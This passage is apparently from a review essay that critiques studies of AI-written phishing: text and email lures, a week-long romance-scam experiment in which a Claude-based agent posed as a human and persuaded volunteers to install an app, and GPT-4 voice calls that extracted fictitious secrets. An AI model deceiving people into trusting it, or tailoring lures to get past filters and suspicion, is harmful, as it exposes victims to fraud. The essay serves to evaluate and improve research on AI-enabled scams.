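Both articles also report that AI matched or outperformed humans about 80% of the time, but by the paper's own count the figure is 72%. GPT-4 got more intended clicks from 12 of the 25 participants, the students got more from 7, and the other 6 were ties, so GPT-4 did at least as well as the students with 18 people. Counting ties as successes raises the figure for either side. By the same method, the students did at least as well as GPT-4 with 13 of 25, or 52%.

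KSL also cites the university as saying that messages mentioning a coworker are 2.3 times more likely to get a click than those from a generic organisation. This can't come from the text-message study, whose participants didn't supply coworkers' names. It probably comes from *Engineered Persuasion*, by the same team, which gives an odds ratio of 2.29 between emails with the most workplace information and those with the least. The odds are the share of people who would click divided by the share who wouldn't, so an odds ratio can be much larger than the ratio of the click rates. Here the rates were 43.0% and 31.9%, a ratio of only 1.3.

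### Emails that everyone knew were fake

*Engineered Persuasion* tested only emails written by GPT-4o, so it can show what extra workplace information adds to an AI-written email, but not whether a person would have written a better one.

Participants knew from the consent page that every email was fake, yet they chose to open the link in 36.9% of cases. People have little reason to open a link they know is phishing, so participants were presumably imagining how they would have reacted if they hadn't known. It's hard to say how accurately people can do this.

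The survey participants' answers don't closely match how real staff behave. For each email, participants had to choose between opening the link, investigating, deleting the email and reporting it, with no option to ignore it. At the university that Hydari and colleagues studied, employees clicked in 12.47% of cases and reported the email in 5.62%, so they usually did neither. In the survey, participants chose to report about 25% of the emails with the least information and 16% of those with the most. Even the lower figure is nearly three times the university's rate. The emails and people differed between the two studies, but the survey seems to have produced too much reporting as well as too much clicking.

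The comparison between levels of information is more trustworthy than the rates, because the same people judged all four levels in the same survey. The fall in reporting is worth testing in a real workplace, where a report can warn the security team about an attack before more people click.

### AI emails against phishing that people had reported

In the user study from *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, 70 people recruited online each rated five emails. Half of them saw three spear phishing emails written by AI, and the other half saw three real phishing emails from an archive run by the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body. Everyone also saw two genuine emails from the defunct energy company Enron. On a suspiciousness scale from 1 to 5, the AI emails averaged 2.75 and the real phishing emails averaged 4.44.

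This gap is far too large to be due to chance, but the baseline was weak. The archive contains only phishing emails that someone had reported, so it probably lacks the most convincing human-written ones.

The models also wrote the AI emails from the Instagram posts of people the participants didn't know, so participants could judge whether an email looked personal but not whether its details were right. The intended recipients might have found a correct detail more convincing, or spotted a mistake that participants would miss. The team acknowledges this limit and describes the ratings as a neutral reader's view, not a measure of how often an attack would succeed.

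The ratings of the genuine emails are another reason for caution. Participants who saw the AI phishing emails rated the genuine ones as more suspicious, at an average of 3.11. Perhaps any email looks odd when it's addressed to a stranger and arrives without context. Participants also rated each email for emotional manipulation and the sender's credibility before they rated its suspiciousness, which may have put them on their guard. The researchers removed the links for safety, which also removed a clue that 16 of the 25 participants in the text-message study had discussed.

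### Do people's ratings predict what they click on?

In *The Phishing Email Suspicion Test (PEST)*, Hakim, Ebner and colleagues (2020) compared suspicion ratings with clicks for the same 84 simulated phishing emails. The clicks came from an earlier field experiment, in which researchers sent each email to about 40 people who didn't know the study was about phishing. Hakim and colleagues then asked 97 students to rate how suspicious these and other emails were.

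The emails that looked more suspicious to the students had tended to get fewer clicks, but the correlation was only −0.22, where 0 would mean no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. The true value could plausibly lie anywhere from almost zero to about −0.4. If we picked two of the emails at random and bet that the less suspicious-looking one got more clicks, we would win roughly 57% of the time, leaving ties aside.

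The ratings may be better than this suggests, because the click rates were imprecise. Each email went to about 40 people, so chance could change its click rate a lot, and 40 of the 84 emails got no clicks. Hakim and colleagues describe the effect as relatively small and in need of replication.

Pehlivanoglu, Shoenfelt and colleagues (2024), in *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype*, tested whether people who do badly in the lab also do badly at home. They had 182 adults rate 40 emails, half of them phishing. The same people also received 60 simulated phishing emails at home over 30 days, without knowing these were part of the study. Those who were worse at telling phishing from genuine emails in the lab were more likely to open the simulated emails, click on links or submit information, but the correlation was again weak, at −0.21. Older people were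 more susceptible in both tests. A rating task can therefore detect a real difference between groups even when it predicts an individual's behaviour poorly.

Neither study compared AI-written with human-written emails, so we don't know how well a gap in ratings between the two kinds of email would predict a gap in clicks. A difference as large as the one in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* would probably show up in some form in real inboxes if the baseline were fair, but the small difference in the text-message study might not.

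### Role play

Some researchers record actions instead of opinions by having participants play an office worker dealing with an inbox. In *URL Inspection Tasks*, Lain, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2025) built a mock email program and gave 2,673 people 15 minutes to clear a fictional employee's inbox. They told participants the purpose was to test a new interface. In the control group, phishing succeeded 74% of the time.

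In the workplace study *Phishing in Organizations*, staff clicked on 5.67% of simulated phishing emails. One reason for the difference is that participants in the role play had to click on the link in every email that seemed genuine. They also had a time limit and nothing of their own to lose. The role-play study was designed to compare several ways of making people check links, and everyone worked under the same conditions, so this isn't a flaw. But we can learn very little from the 74% about how often phishing succeeds at work.

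Role play may also distort comparisons between types of phishing. Gupta, Gupta and colleagues (2015), in *Abusing Phone Numbers and Cross-Application Features for Crafting Targeted Attacks*, ran a role play about messaging apps with 314 people. Untargeted phishing succeeded 35.5% of the time, spear phishing 54.3%, and phishing that exploited the target's friendships 69.2%. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* cites an older experiment with real emails to students, in which using a target's social network raised the success rate from 16% to 72%. The highest rates are similar, but the baseline was much higher in the role play, so exploiting friendships only about doubled the success rate there, compared with a 4.5-fold increase in the experiment with real emails.

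Role play could have this effect if it makes people more willing to click on everything, since click rates have more room to rise for weak lures than for strong ones. The two experiments also differed in their participants, messages and dates, so they can't show how much of the gap is due to role play. If role play had the same effect in a comparison of AI and human lures, it would make the weaker author look better than it should.

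### What happens when phishing is rare?

All 12 cards in the text-message study and all the emails in *Engineered Persuasion* were phishing, as were three of the five emails that each participant rated in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*. In detection tests, phishing often makes up half the emails, as it did in Hakim and colleagues' test and in *It's the deceiver and the receiver*. Hakim and colleagues cite an estimate that 1 in 392 real emails is phishing. If this is right, an email in their test was about 200 times as likely to be phishing as one in ordinary life.

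In *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018), participants did a simulated clerical job that involved 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate than at the higher ones. At 1%, each participant met only three attacks, so the results are more informative about the group than about any one participant.

The same thing happens when people search images for rare objects. Untrained searchers can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Research on airport baggage, reviewed in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, suggests that people demand stronger evidence before reporting a target when targets are rare, so they raise fewer false alarms but miss more real targets.

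A simple model shows how this shift can change a comparison between AI and human lures. Suppose a reader gives every email a suspicion score and flags any email above a cut-off. Scores for each type of email follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Genuine emails average 0, AI lures 1.5 and human lures 2, so the AI lures are harder to spot. When phishing is common, the reader sets the cut-off at 1. When it's rare, the reader raises the cut-off to 2 to avoid flagging so many genuine emails.

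| | Phishing common | Phishing rare |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine emails wrongly flagged | 16% | 2% |
| Human lures missed | 16% | 50% |
| AI lures missed | 31% | 69% |
| AI miss rate divided by human miss rate | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| AI miss rate minus human miss rate | 15 points | 19 points |

The lures and the reader's skill are the same in both columns. In this example, a test with too much phishing makes people look much better at detection than they are. It also exaggerates AI's relative advantage and understates its absolute advantage. With other numbers, the distortion would be larger or smaller, so researchers can't apply a standard correction.

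Workplace simulations come closer to the real frequency because the test email arrives among ordinary work. They also test people while they are busy. *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load* notes that people at work often read email under time pressure while doing several other things, which most judgement tasks leave out. But frequent simulations also make phishing less rare. In visual search research, occasional bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare targets, and a monthly phishing test provides roughly the same thing.

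### Would the message have arrived?

Companies that run phishing simulations usually set their mail systems to let the test emails through, which makes sense for training and for studying how people react. In a real attack, though, the message has to get past the filter first. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* argues that delivery is the attacker's main obstacle now that AI has made writing the messages cheap.

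If a filter stopped the same share of every kind of email, exempting them would leave the ratio between two lures unchanged. But filters may stop one kind more than another. The number of clicks per email sent is the share delivered multiplied by the click rate among those delivered. In the invented example below, 5% of people who receive a generic human-written email click on it, as do 10% of those who receive a tailored AI email:

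| | Generic human emails delivered | Tailored AI emails delivered | Clicks per 1,000 sent, human | Clicks per 1,000 sent, AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt from the filter | 100% | 100% | 50 | 100 | 2 |
| Filter mostly stops mass mailings | 20% | 80% | 10 | 80 | 8 |
| Filter mostly stops AI text | 80% | 40% | 40 | 40 | 1 |

The second row is plausible because thousands of identical emails are easier to recognise than thousands of different ones. If it's right, simulations underestimate the advantage of tailored AI phishing over mass mailings. In the 2024 experiment by Heiding and colleagues, filters sometimes blocked early versions of the generic control email but none of the AI emails.

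The third row also has some support. In the text-message study, participants correctly identified who wrote a message only 52% of the time, about as often as they would by guessing. A simple classifier was right nearly 89% of the time on messages for people it had not seen in training, even after the team standardised the links, removed the emojis and made the messages equally long. A filter might therefore use differences that people can't see. But the classifier only had to separate one model's messages from those of one group of students, and an attacker could reword the text to avoid detection.

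Czybik and colleagues tested the spam filter in Braunschweig, and it flagged 1 of 3,949 emails. For that filter and emails like these, the true flagging rate is unlikely to be much above 0.1%. This is good evidence that the emails' wording would not have caused the filter to block them, and that the click rates don't depend on messages it would have caught.

Even if a study's email gets past a spam filter, a criminal's email with the same text might not. Besides the text, filters check the sending server's reputation, where the links lead and how many similar messages arrive together. Criminals may have to use a new or suspect domain, and once a few recipients report an email, the provider can block the rest. Other organisations use different filters, which may be stricter.

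The test also can't show whether filters treat human-written and AI-written emails differently. The expert in Braunschweig wrote only 100 tailored emails. Even if the filter let all of them through, it might still stop up to about 3% of such emails in the long run. To measure the difference, researchers would have to send large numbers of both human-written and AI-written emails from an outside server that isn't exempt from filtering, and count how many arrive.

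Sawyer and Hancock describe a "prevalence paradox", in which better automated defences make attacks rarer, so people miss a larger share of those that get through. Emails that evade a strong filter could therefore have a higher click rate than the same emails would in an office with a weak one, even though fewer arrive. A simulation that bypasses the filter can measure that click rate, but not how many of the attacker's emails would have reached anyone.

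## Is a click the right outcome?

A click shows only that a person or a program opened the link. An attacker gains little from a click unless it leads to a stolen password, an infected computer or a payment. The click also matters less to the defender if someone reports the email a minute later. Researchers could count several other outcomes, but each also has gaps.

### What each outcome misses

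Researchers usually detect whether an email was opened by putting a tiny image in it and logging when the image loads. Many email programs block such images, so the count of opened emails can be far too low. In the first simulated attack in *A Study of Different Awareness Campaigns in a Company* (2023), 26% of employees clicked the link, but the image loaded for only 6%, so at least three-quarters of those who clicked were never recorded as having opened the email. Some mail services load every image in advance, which records opens that never happened.

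A click log doesn't record why someone clicked. Some people believe the email, some suspect it and want to see where the link goes, and some tap the link by accident on a phone.

Entering a password is better evidence than a click that the deception worked, because a curious person can click, look at the page and leave. But wary people sometimes type a made-up password, and because of data protection concerns, the company in *Phishing in Organizations* did not record whether passwords were valid. Password entry also doesn't suit every attack. For three of the eight emails in that study, the dangerous step was enabling macros, small programs inside a document, in an attachment.

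Reports show how much warning the security team gets, but they don't count people who recognise phishing and delete it. The university in Braunschweig had told staff to delete suspicious emails, so a low reporting rate there would have been little evidence that staff failed to recognise phishing. Employees can also click on an email and then report it, so Hydari and colleagues separately counted reports from people who had not clicked.

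Harmless tests can't measure financial losses, so to estimate attackers' profits, Heiding and colleagues needed the probability that a click leads to a payment. They found no credible figure for phishing, so they borrowed three from marketing (0.6%, 2.35% and 7.9%). After subtracting what the attacker could have earned in an ordinary American job, fully automated phishing loses $11 an hour at the lowest rate and makes $310 an hour at the highest.

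Bethany and colleagues cite research on real attacks, in which Oest and others found that at least 7.42% of visitors to phishing sites gave up their credentials and then suffered fraudulent transactions. This is close to the highest of the three marketing rates. But a few campaigns accounted for most of the victims, so the average may poorly predict the rate for any particular lure.

### How many clicks are automatic?

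Some security software opens the links in incoming emails to check where they lead. The researchers' server may log this as a click even if the recipient never saw the message. Studies rarely publish the number of such clicks, so the size of the error is largely unknown.

*What You See is Not What You Get* (2023) gives a rough idea of how much odd activity a study can contain. The researchers sent a phishing email to 12,639 addresses at one organisation. They removed 27 users with more than 20 recorded opens and clicks, and 22 who had clicked from more than one email program. After these and other exclusions, 285 people who had clicked remained. Even if all 49 removed users had clicked, they would have been at most 15% of everyone who clicked.

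Some of the 49 were probably people who clicked on their phone and again on a computer. But software that opens each link only once would have looked like an ordinary user and stayed in the data. The 15% is therefore a limit only on conspicuous activity, not on all automatic clicks.

Researchers can do more to filter out automated clicks. They can discard clicks that arrive within seconds of delivery, though this also removes those from people who were reading their email at the time. They can also include an invisible link that only software would open, or ask the organisation to exempt the test emails from link checking. In Braunschweig the spam filter exempted the sending server, which probably helped.

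The emails in the 2024 experiment by Heiding and colleagues were not exempt from email filters, and the team describes no check for automatic clicks. Participants were randomly assigned to the four groups, so software should have opened links about equally often in each. The control group had only 3 clicks from 26 people, so automatic clicks are unlikely to explain most of the AI group's 14, unless filters checked the AI emails more often.

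Even when automatic clicks affect both lures equally, they distort the risk ratio. Suppose people click on 4% of human-written emails and 8% of AI-written ones, and software opens the links in 3% of all emails. The recorded click rates will be about 6.9% and 10.8%. The ratio falls from 2 to 1.6, while the difference remains about 4 percentage points. If the software checks one kind of email more than the other, it can create a difference where none exists.

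### Can the ranking change?

A lure that gets more clicks may still get fewer passwords, because the share of clickers who go on to enter one varies widely. In simulated attacks by NCC Group, a security consultancy, about half of clicks led to captured credentials overall, but only a third did in the health sector and nearly all did in transport.

Suppose 15% of staff at a health organisation and 8% at a transport company click on a phishing link. If about a third of the health staff who click then give up a password, and nearly all of the transport staff who click do, the organisations lose passwords from about 5% and nearly 8% of their staff. The health organisation looks almost twice as vulnerable if we count clicks, but less vulnerable if we count passwords.

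The lure that gets more clicks could still collect fewer passwords. People who click on a password-reset email already expect to type a password, while people who click on a conference invitation may be surprised when the page asks for one. In Czybik and colleagues' Braunschweig study, most of the AI-tailored emails were closer to the invitation, and the human-written generic email was about a password. The team recorded only clicks. If they had counted passwords, the tailored emails' lead might have been smaller or even reversed. Researchers can check for this by logging both, as Bethany and colleagues did.

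### The 2.47 million simulated attacks

Pistachio, a company that sells phishing simulations, argues against relying on click rates in an analysis that the security press covered in September 2026. *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing* (Townsend, 2026) describes it as an analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks.

Pistachio's *A Year of Phishing Behaviour in SMB and Mid-Market Organisations* reports that the company sent 2,473,158 simulated emails to 1,288 organisations, but its findings rest on much less data. Every finding comes from the 648 organisations with a complete 12-month record, which had 123,692 users. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Companies may be measuring phishing resilience the wrong way*, the analysis of changes over time covers 354,962 simulations, or 14% of the total.

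Clicks and credential leaks peaked about six months into the training programme. Between then and month 12, clicks fell by 27%, leaks by 41% and reports by 19%. Staff therefore seem to have improved as measured by clicks or leaks, but to have got worse as measured by reports.

Pistachio emphasises the ratio of reports to clicks, which rose from 1.3 at three months to 1.8 at twelve. The other figures imply that it was already about 1.6 at six months, so most of the improvement came while clicks were still rising. After that, the ratio rose only because reports fell more slowly than clicks. If a company's reports drop from 100 to 50 while its clicks drop from 50 to 10, its ratio improves from 2 to 5, but its security team gets half as many warnings.

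The average number of simulations per user also fell, from 3.5 at the six-month stage to 2.8 at the 12-month stage. Pogorelec suggests that more frequent testing helps to explain the six-month peak, which would make sense if Pistachio counted clicks per person rather than per email. In that case, sending a fifth fewer emails would by itself have reduced clicks, leaks and reports by about a fifth. Per email, clicks would have fallen by only about 9% and leaks by 26%, and reports would hardly have changed.

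Pistachio's analysis compares overlapping groups of users across stages, not the same people throughout, and it leaves out organisations without a complete year of data. It apparently had no untrained comparison group. Pistachio also sells the kind of test it recommends, in which the difficulty adapts to each user. The analysis doesn't compare AI-written with human-written emails, but it does support the narrower point that clicks, leaks and reports can change by very different amounts.

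### Clicks out of how many?

Heiding and colleagues soundly calculated click rates from everyone in each group, but they didn't log who opened the emails, so we don't know how many of the 57 people who didn't click had seen one. Among people who saw an AI email, the click rate could be anywhere from 54%, if everyone in the group saw it, to 100%, if only the people who clicked did.

If the same share of each group missed the email, the ratio of their click rates would not change. But in groups this small, the shares could differ by chance. Suppose 12 people in the control group and 6 in the AI group never saw their email. Among the rest, the click rates would be 21% and 70%, and the ratio would be 3.3 instead of 4.7.

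Czybik and colleagues say they use delivered emails for click rates, but their 10.0% for AI-tailored emails, as mentioned earlier, is a share of emails sent. This affects the comparison with the AI-written generic email:

| Denominator | AI-tailored | AI-written generic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published (mixed) | 10.0% (330 of 3,310 sent) | 3.7% (65 of 1,735 delivered) | 2.7 |
| Emails delivered | 10.4% (330 of 3,177) | 3.7% (65 of 1,735) | 2.8 |
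| Emails sent | 10.0% (330 of 3,310) | 3.0% (65 of 2,165) | 3.3 |

The slip makes the tailored emails look slightly less effective than they were. Using emails sent throughout would have been consistent but would have overstated the effect of tailoring, because more of the generic emails went to addresses that no longer worked. (None of these ratios corrects for the other differences between the people who got each kind of email.)

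A study can also count only people who opened the email. In *What You See is Not What You Get*, 12% of those who opened the email clicked, compared with about 2% of all addresses. The 12% figure is a better measure of how people react, because the organisation keeps addresses for former staff who probably never read their email.

The subject line influences who opens an email, so counting only openers can undo the benefit of random assignment. Suppose researchers send each of two lures to 1,000 people. The first gets 500 opens and 50 clicks, and the second gets 200 opens and 40 clicks. The second has twice the click rate among openers (20% against 10%), even though the first gets more clicks. It's safer to base the main comparison on everyone assigned to each lure and report the rate among openers as extra information.

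A rate per person can also be much higher than a rate per email. Pistachio reports that 30.27% of users in technical development clicked at least once during the year. If each of them got 12 emails, a 3% chance of clicking on each one would produce about the same figure.

### Can people tell phishing from genuine email?

Even with the right denominator, a low click rate doesn't prove that people recognise phishing. They may click on fewer links of any kind. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, measures how well people can tell two things apart separately from their general tendency to respond one way or the other.

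To apply it, researchers need to know how people treat genuine emails too. Let P be the share of phishing emails people click on and G the share of genuine ones. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(10%) is −1.28. Then:

ability to tell them apart (known as d′) = z(G) − z(P)

readiness to click = ½ × (z(G) + z(P))

In this invented example, a company tries two ways to reduce clicks on phishing:

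| | Phishing clicked | Genuine emails clicked | Ability (d′) | Readiness to click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% | 90% | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| After a frightening warning | 10% | 80% | 2.1 | −0.2 |
| After useful training | 10% | 90% | 2.6 | 0 |

Both methods halve the click rate on phishing emails. After the warning, however, staff are no better at recognising phishing, and they ignore twice as many genuine emails. An ordinary phishing simulation would show the same improvement for both methods because it includes no genuine emails. *Engineered Persuasion* has the same limitation and states that it was not designed to test detection in a mixed inbox.

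Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis applied signal detection theory to phishing in 2016. They asked people whether emails were phishing and what they would do with them. Performance differed between the two tasks, so the tasks are not interchangeable as measures.

In a chart comparing how well people and language models detect phishing, Heiding and colleagues count everyone who did not click as having detected the email. By that measure, 88% of the control group detected the workshop email, including anyone who never saw it or had no interest in a workshop.

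The same method can also help compare lures. Suppose 10% of people click on a human-written lure about a password, and 30% click on an honest email about the same thing. For research invitations, 20% click on an AI-written lure and 50% click on an honest invitation. The AI lure gets twice as many clicks as the human one because people like invitations, not because it is more deceptive; people are slightly better at telling it from its honest counterpart (a d′ of 0.84 against 0.76).

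### Is it a mistake to click on a good invitation?

Heiding and colleagues point out that a well-made phishing email may differ from a legitimate one only in the sender's intentions. If a student gets a plausible invitation to join a project in their field, following the link is a sensible way to find out more. Someone who refused to open any such link would be safer but would miss real opportunities. The researchers told participants in the debriefing that opening links was a natural part of being online and that it wasn't bad to have clicked.

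The team in that experiment sent the emails from its own domain, and participants who were suspicious most often cited the sender as the reason. A careful reader could therefore have had doubts, but an unfamiliar address is weak evidence of phishing when genuine invitations also come from strangers.

When the lure is an invitation, the mistake often comes after the click, when the page asks for a password or payment that an honest invitation wouldn't need. A study that measures only clicks can show that the AI wrote an attractive invitation, but not that people would have given the password or payment.

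### The case for clicks

Despite these problems, researchers have good reasons to count clicks. Clicks are easy to record, since each recipient only needs a unique link. CREST's *Phishing your staff* also found that 88% of organisations measured click rates in simulated phishing, so researchers can compare a new result with many others, provided that the denominators match.

Clicks are also relatively harmless. To measure password entry, researchers have to build a fake login page and persuade people to type something secret into it. They can reduce the risk by recording only that someone submitted the form, but then they can't check whether the password was real.

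Because clicks are more common than password entries, a study needs fewer people to detect a difference in click rates. Suppose a human-written lure gets clicks from 12% of recipients and passwords from 3%, and an AI lure gets 1.5 times as many of each. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 550 people per group if they counted clicks and about 2,500 if they counted passwords.

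In studies of who writes better phishing emails, the best argument for measuring clicks is that a click is the last step that depends mainly on the message. Whether someone then enters a password also depends on the fake website, so a poor website could hide a real difference between two authors. But in a study of how much damage an attack would do, the website is part of the attack, and measuring only clicks leaves it out.

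## What changes when the AI holds a conversation?

In most tests so far, researchers sent people a message and recorded what they did next. Many scams take much longer. In a romance-baiting scam (often called "pig butchering"), criminals may open with a text that seems to have gone to the wrong number. They spend weeks or months becoming the target's friend or partner before they suggest a fake investment. The first message only has to get a reply, so a study of that message would miss most of what the scammers do.

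Building a target's trust takes a lot of labour. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations, many of them victims of trafficking. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff made first contact with targets or built their trust. AI could do this work for very little money. Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, had language models play both the seller and the buyer in a marketplace scam, at a cost of about 2.5 cents per conversation that ended in a payment. No people took part, so the simulation can't show how real buyers would respond.

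### The romance-scam experiment

Gressel and colleagues recruited 36 volunteers, mostly from the lead author's university, and used four of them for a pilot. Of the 32 who started the main study, 10 withdrew and 22 finished. Each participant texted two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a person, and the other was an AI agent, built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that posed as a person. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install an app.

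The AI persuaded 46% of participants and the human persuaded 18%. The paper gives only these percentages, but 4 of 22 is 18%, and the closest match to 46% is 10 of 22 (45.5%), so the headline result probably depends on 14 installations.

Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant but report no test of it. Since everyone received both requests, whether the difference is significant depends on how many people agreed to both. Ten people installed the AI's app and four installed the human's. The usual exact test gives a significant result only if all four of those who installed the human's app also installed the AI's. If one of them didn't, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time.

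The evidence on trust is stronger. In a survey at the end of the week, participants rated their trust in the AI at an average of 3.78 out of 5 and in the human at 3.31, a gap that would rarely arise by chance. The AI's lead was clearest on emotional trust, such as whether the partner would want to listen. Its lead on reliability, such as whether the partner would keep a promise, could easily be due to chance. Someone deciding whether to hand over their savings might care more about reliability.

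### What did participants agree to?

The volunteers signed up for a study of how people form relationships online. They agreed to let the researchers record their chats, and they earned a small payment if they chatted for all seven days and completed the survey. Their chat partners introduced themselves as part of the study team.

The final request was very different from a scammer's. The app was harmless and came from an official app store, and the AI's plan for the last day included mentioning that the study was about to end. Participants could reasonably have taken the request as one more task, or assumed that a university wouldn't let its staff send them anything dangerous. A scam victim sends money to a stranger who has no institution behind them. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that the stakes were lower and say that the 46% doesn't predict financial loss.

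Trust in the study probably made participants more willing to install both apps, but it didn't necessarily exaggerate the AI's advantage. Suppose 10% of participants would have installed any app that a study partner mentioned. Among the rest, the AI would have persuaded 40% and the human 9%, a ratio of 4.5 instead of 2.6. If trust in the study helped both partners equally, it made the AI's relative advantage look smaller than it was.

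But it may have helped the AI more, because the two requests differed. The human recommended a puzzle game. The AI asked participants to try and review a productivity app that its character had supposedly helped improve, a project it had first mentioned two days earlier. Reviewing an app is a favour to a friend, and it also looks more like a research task than playing a game does. Some participants may also have found the app more useful than the game.

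In *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans*, a WIRED article by Greenberg (2026), the researchers explained the mismatch by saying that two identical requests might have made participants suspicious. That is a good reason to use two apps, but not to give the AI the same one every time. If the team had swapped the apps for a random half of the participants, neither partner would have had the easier request overall.

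### Who were the "human scammers"?

Press coverage in July and August 2026 made the human partners sound much more expert than they were. Prada (2026) called one of the two partners "a human scammer" in VICE's *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds*. Greenberg wrote that the researchers described this person as an expert in romance scams. According to the paper, the human partners came from the lead author's university, had six hours of training and chatted as part of their regular jobs.

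Gressel and colleagues point out that the human partners lacked the experience and desperation of real scammers, and that a criminal syndicate would probably do better. The study therefore has a weak baseline, as many of the email studies do. The paper also doesn't report how many people played the human partner. If there were only one or two, the AI may have done better because they happened to be dull conversationalists.

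Other details changed in the retelling. In the Accounting Today article *Study finds bots more effective scammers than humans*, Gaetano (2026) called the harmless app "sketchy". Greenberg reported that the apps were different and that installing one was only a loose proxy for a fraudulent investment, but Prada mentioned neither point. Neither Greenberg nor Prada mentioned that the partners introduced themselves as part of the study team.

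The human partners may also have known too much about the study. They belonged to the research team and had learned scam tactics, so they knew roughly what it was about. The paper says participants didn't know one partner was an AI, but not whether the human partners knew. People who expect to lose to an AI, or who feel bad about manipulating a volunteer, may try less hard without meaning to. Researchers could reduce this problem by hiring outsiders, paying them for each success and not telling them about the AI.

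Both partners followed a seven-day plan based on scammers' own manuals, though they could choose their own words. Using a plan is realistic, since one trafficking victim described copying and pasting from scripts. It also means the experiment can't show how well a gifted human would do without a plan.

### Speed and effort

The AI agent usually replied within minutes and could send a friendly message to restart the conversation when a participant went quiet. Participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI, which Gressel and colleagues take as a sign that they found it more engaging. But people also write more to someone who writes to them more. The paper doesn't report how many messages each partner sent or how quickly the human partners replied, so we can't separate the effect of the AI's skill from the effect of how often and how quickly it wrote.

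Whether the AI's speed advantage over human operators is a design flaw depends on the research question. To find out whether AI is better at winning trust, researchers should give the AI and the human operators the same time and a similar number of messages. To compare two ways of running a scam, they should let the AI use its full speed, because an attacker would. The human operators should then have a scammer's workload, which can mean dozens of conversations at once.

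Participants also had to divide their attention between the two partners. Time spent chatting to the AI may have left less for the human, which would widen the gap between their results. Real victims don't usually have to choose between two new friends. However, this design needs fewer participants, because each person's general willingness to trust others affects both partners' results.

### Who drops out, and who suspects?

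Nearly a third of those who started the main study left before the end. The paper says in one place that they left for reasons unrelated to the study, and in another that they lacked time or interest. If we count all ten dropouts as refusing both requests, compliance falls to 31% with the AI's request and 13% with the human's. The ratio stays the same, but the difference shrinks from 27 percentage points to 19.

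Drop-out can distort results more when each person has only one partner. Suppose an AI and a human each start conversations with 100 people. Eighty stay with the AI and 40 stay with the human, and half of those who stay do as their partner asks. Among people who finish, both partners have a 50% success rate, but the AI has persuaded 40 people and the human only 20. As with unopened emails, it's safer to count everyone who started. Even then, as Gressel and colleagues acknowledge, a study that requires people to chat every day can't show whether an AI would hold a stranger's interest.

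After the survey on trust, the researchers told participants that one partner was an AI, and 20 of the 22 correctly guessed which. Greenberg reports that only one had worked it out unprompted. The researchers attribute the correct guesses to hindsight, which is plausible, but some participants may have suspected one partner earlier without saying so. Someone who suspects they are talking to an AI might install its app out of curiosity. The romance study would have benefited from asking about such suspicions before revealing the AI, as the interviewers did in *Who are you?* (2026), a study of an AI that impersonated a particular person in chat.

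Anthropic, which makes Claude, told Greenberg that the experiment used a model from early 2025 that is no longer available. It said a newer model, Claude Opus 5, responded appropriately in 97% of simulated romance-scam conversations. The researchers replied that this figure probably covers full scams, including the investment pitch, and not the friendly conversation they had studied.

### Voice phishing

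Phone scams also depend on conversation, but a call lasts minutes instead of weeks. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) connected GPT-4 Turbo to speech software and had it phone 240 paid volunteers. ("Vishing" is short for voice phishing.) Each volunteer played a secretary at an invented company and took three calls. Two were innocent, and in the third the AI tried to get the chief executive's direct number, a password or a social security number, all fictitious.

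The researchers gave four groups increasingly strong warnings. They published the first and last counts below, and the middle two can be worked out from their list of failed calls.

| Instructions | Gave away the information |
|---|---|
| Be professional | 46 of 60 (77%) |
| Also, don't give confidential information to unknown callers | 35 of 60 (58%) |
| The same, with examples of confidential information | 23 of 60 (38%) |
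| Stronger warning, mentioning past phone attacks on the company | 20 of 60 (33%) |

The warnings probably caused most of this fall, although the researchers tested the groups one after another instead of assigning people at random. The overall rate of 52% is weak evidence about real calls, because this was a role play. In *Sounds Vishy*, the published version, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) warn against applying the results directly to the real world. The experiment also had no human caller, so it can't show whether the AI did better or worse than a person would have.

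When the researchers revealed that the callers were AI, 82% of the volunteers said they had realised this immediately or after a few exchanges. More than half had given away the information anyway, so an AI caller may not need to pass as human. But in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, a 2026 study of recorded scam calls, listeners couldn't reliably tell AI voices from human ones. Pauses may make AI easier to recognise in live calls. About three-quarters of Figueiredo's volunteers noticed at least occasional delays. Slow replies would have put the AI at a disadvantage in a comparison with human callers, whereas fast replies probably helped it in the romance study.

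Of the 1,099 people who signed up for the calls, 781 left without submitting anything, possibly because many had only reserved a place. The researchers also rejected 20 people who let a call go to an answering machine, though a real attacker would have to count those calls as failures.

A much larger study, *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Verdun and colleagues, 2026), followed in July 2026. It played recordings of scam calls to 4,100 US adults or showed them transcripts. Across five kinds of scam, 16.5% said they would or might comply, and the figure reached 36% for calls from a supposed relative in distress. The best AI voices got ratings similar to those of the human voices included for comparison. But participants only judged a finished call, so the study can't show how well an AI adapts to what a victim says. Counting "might comply" as success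 is also generous, because a scammer profits only if the victim actually complies.

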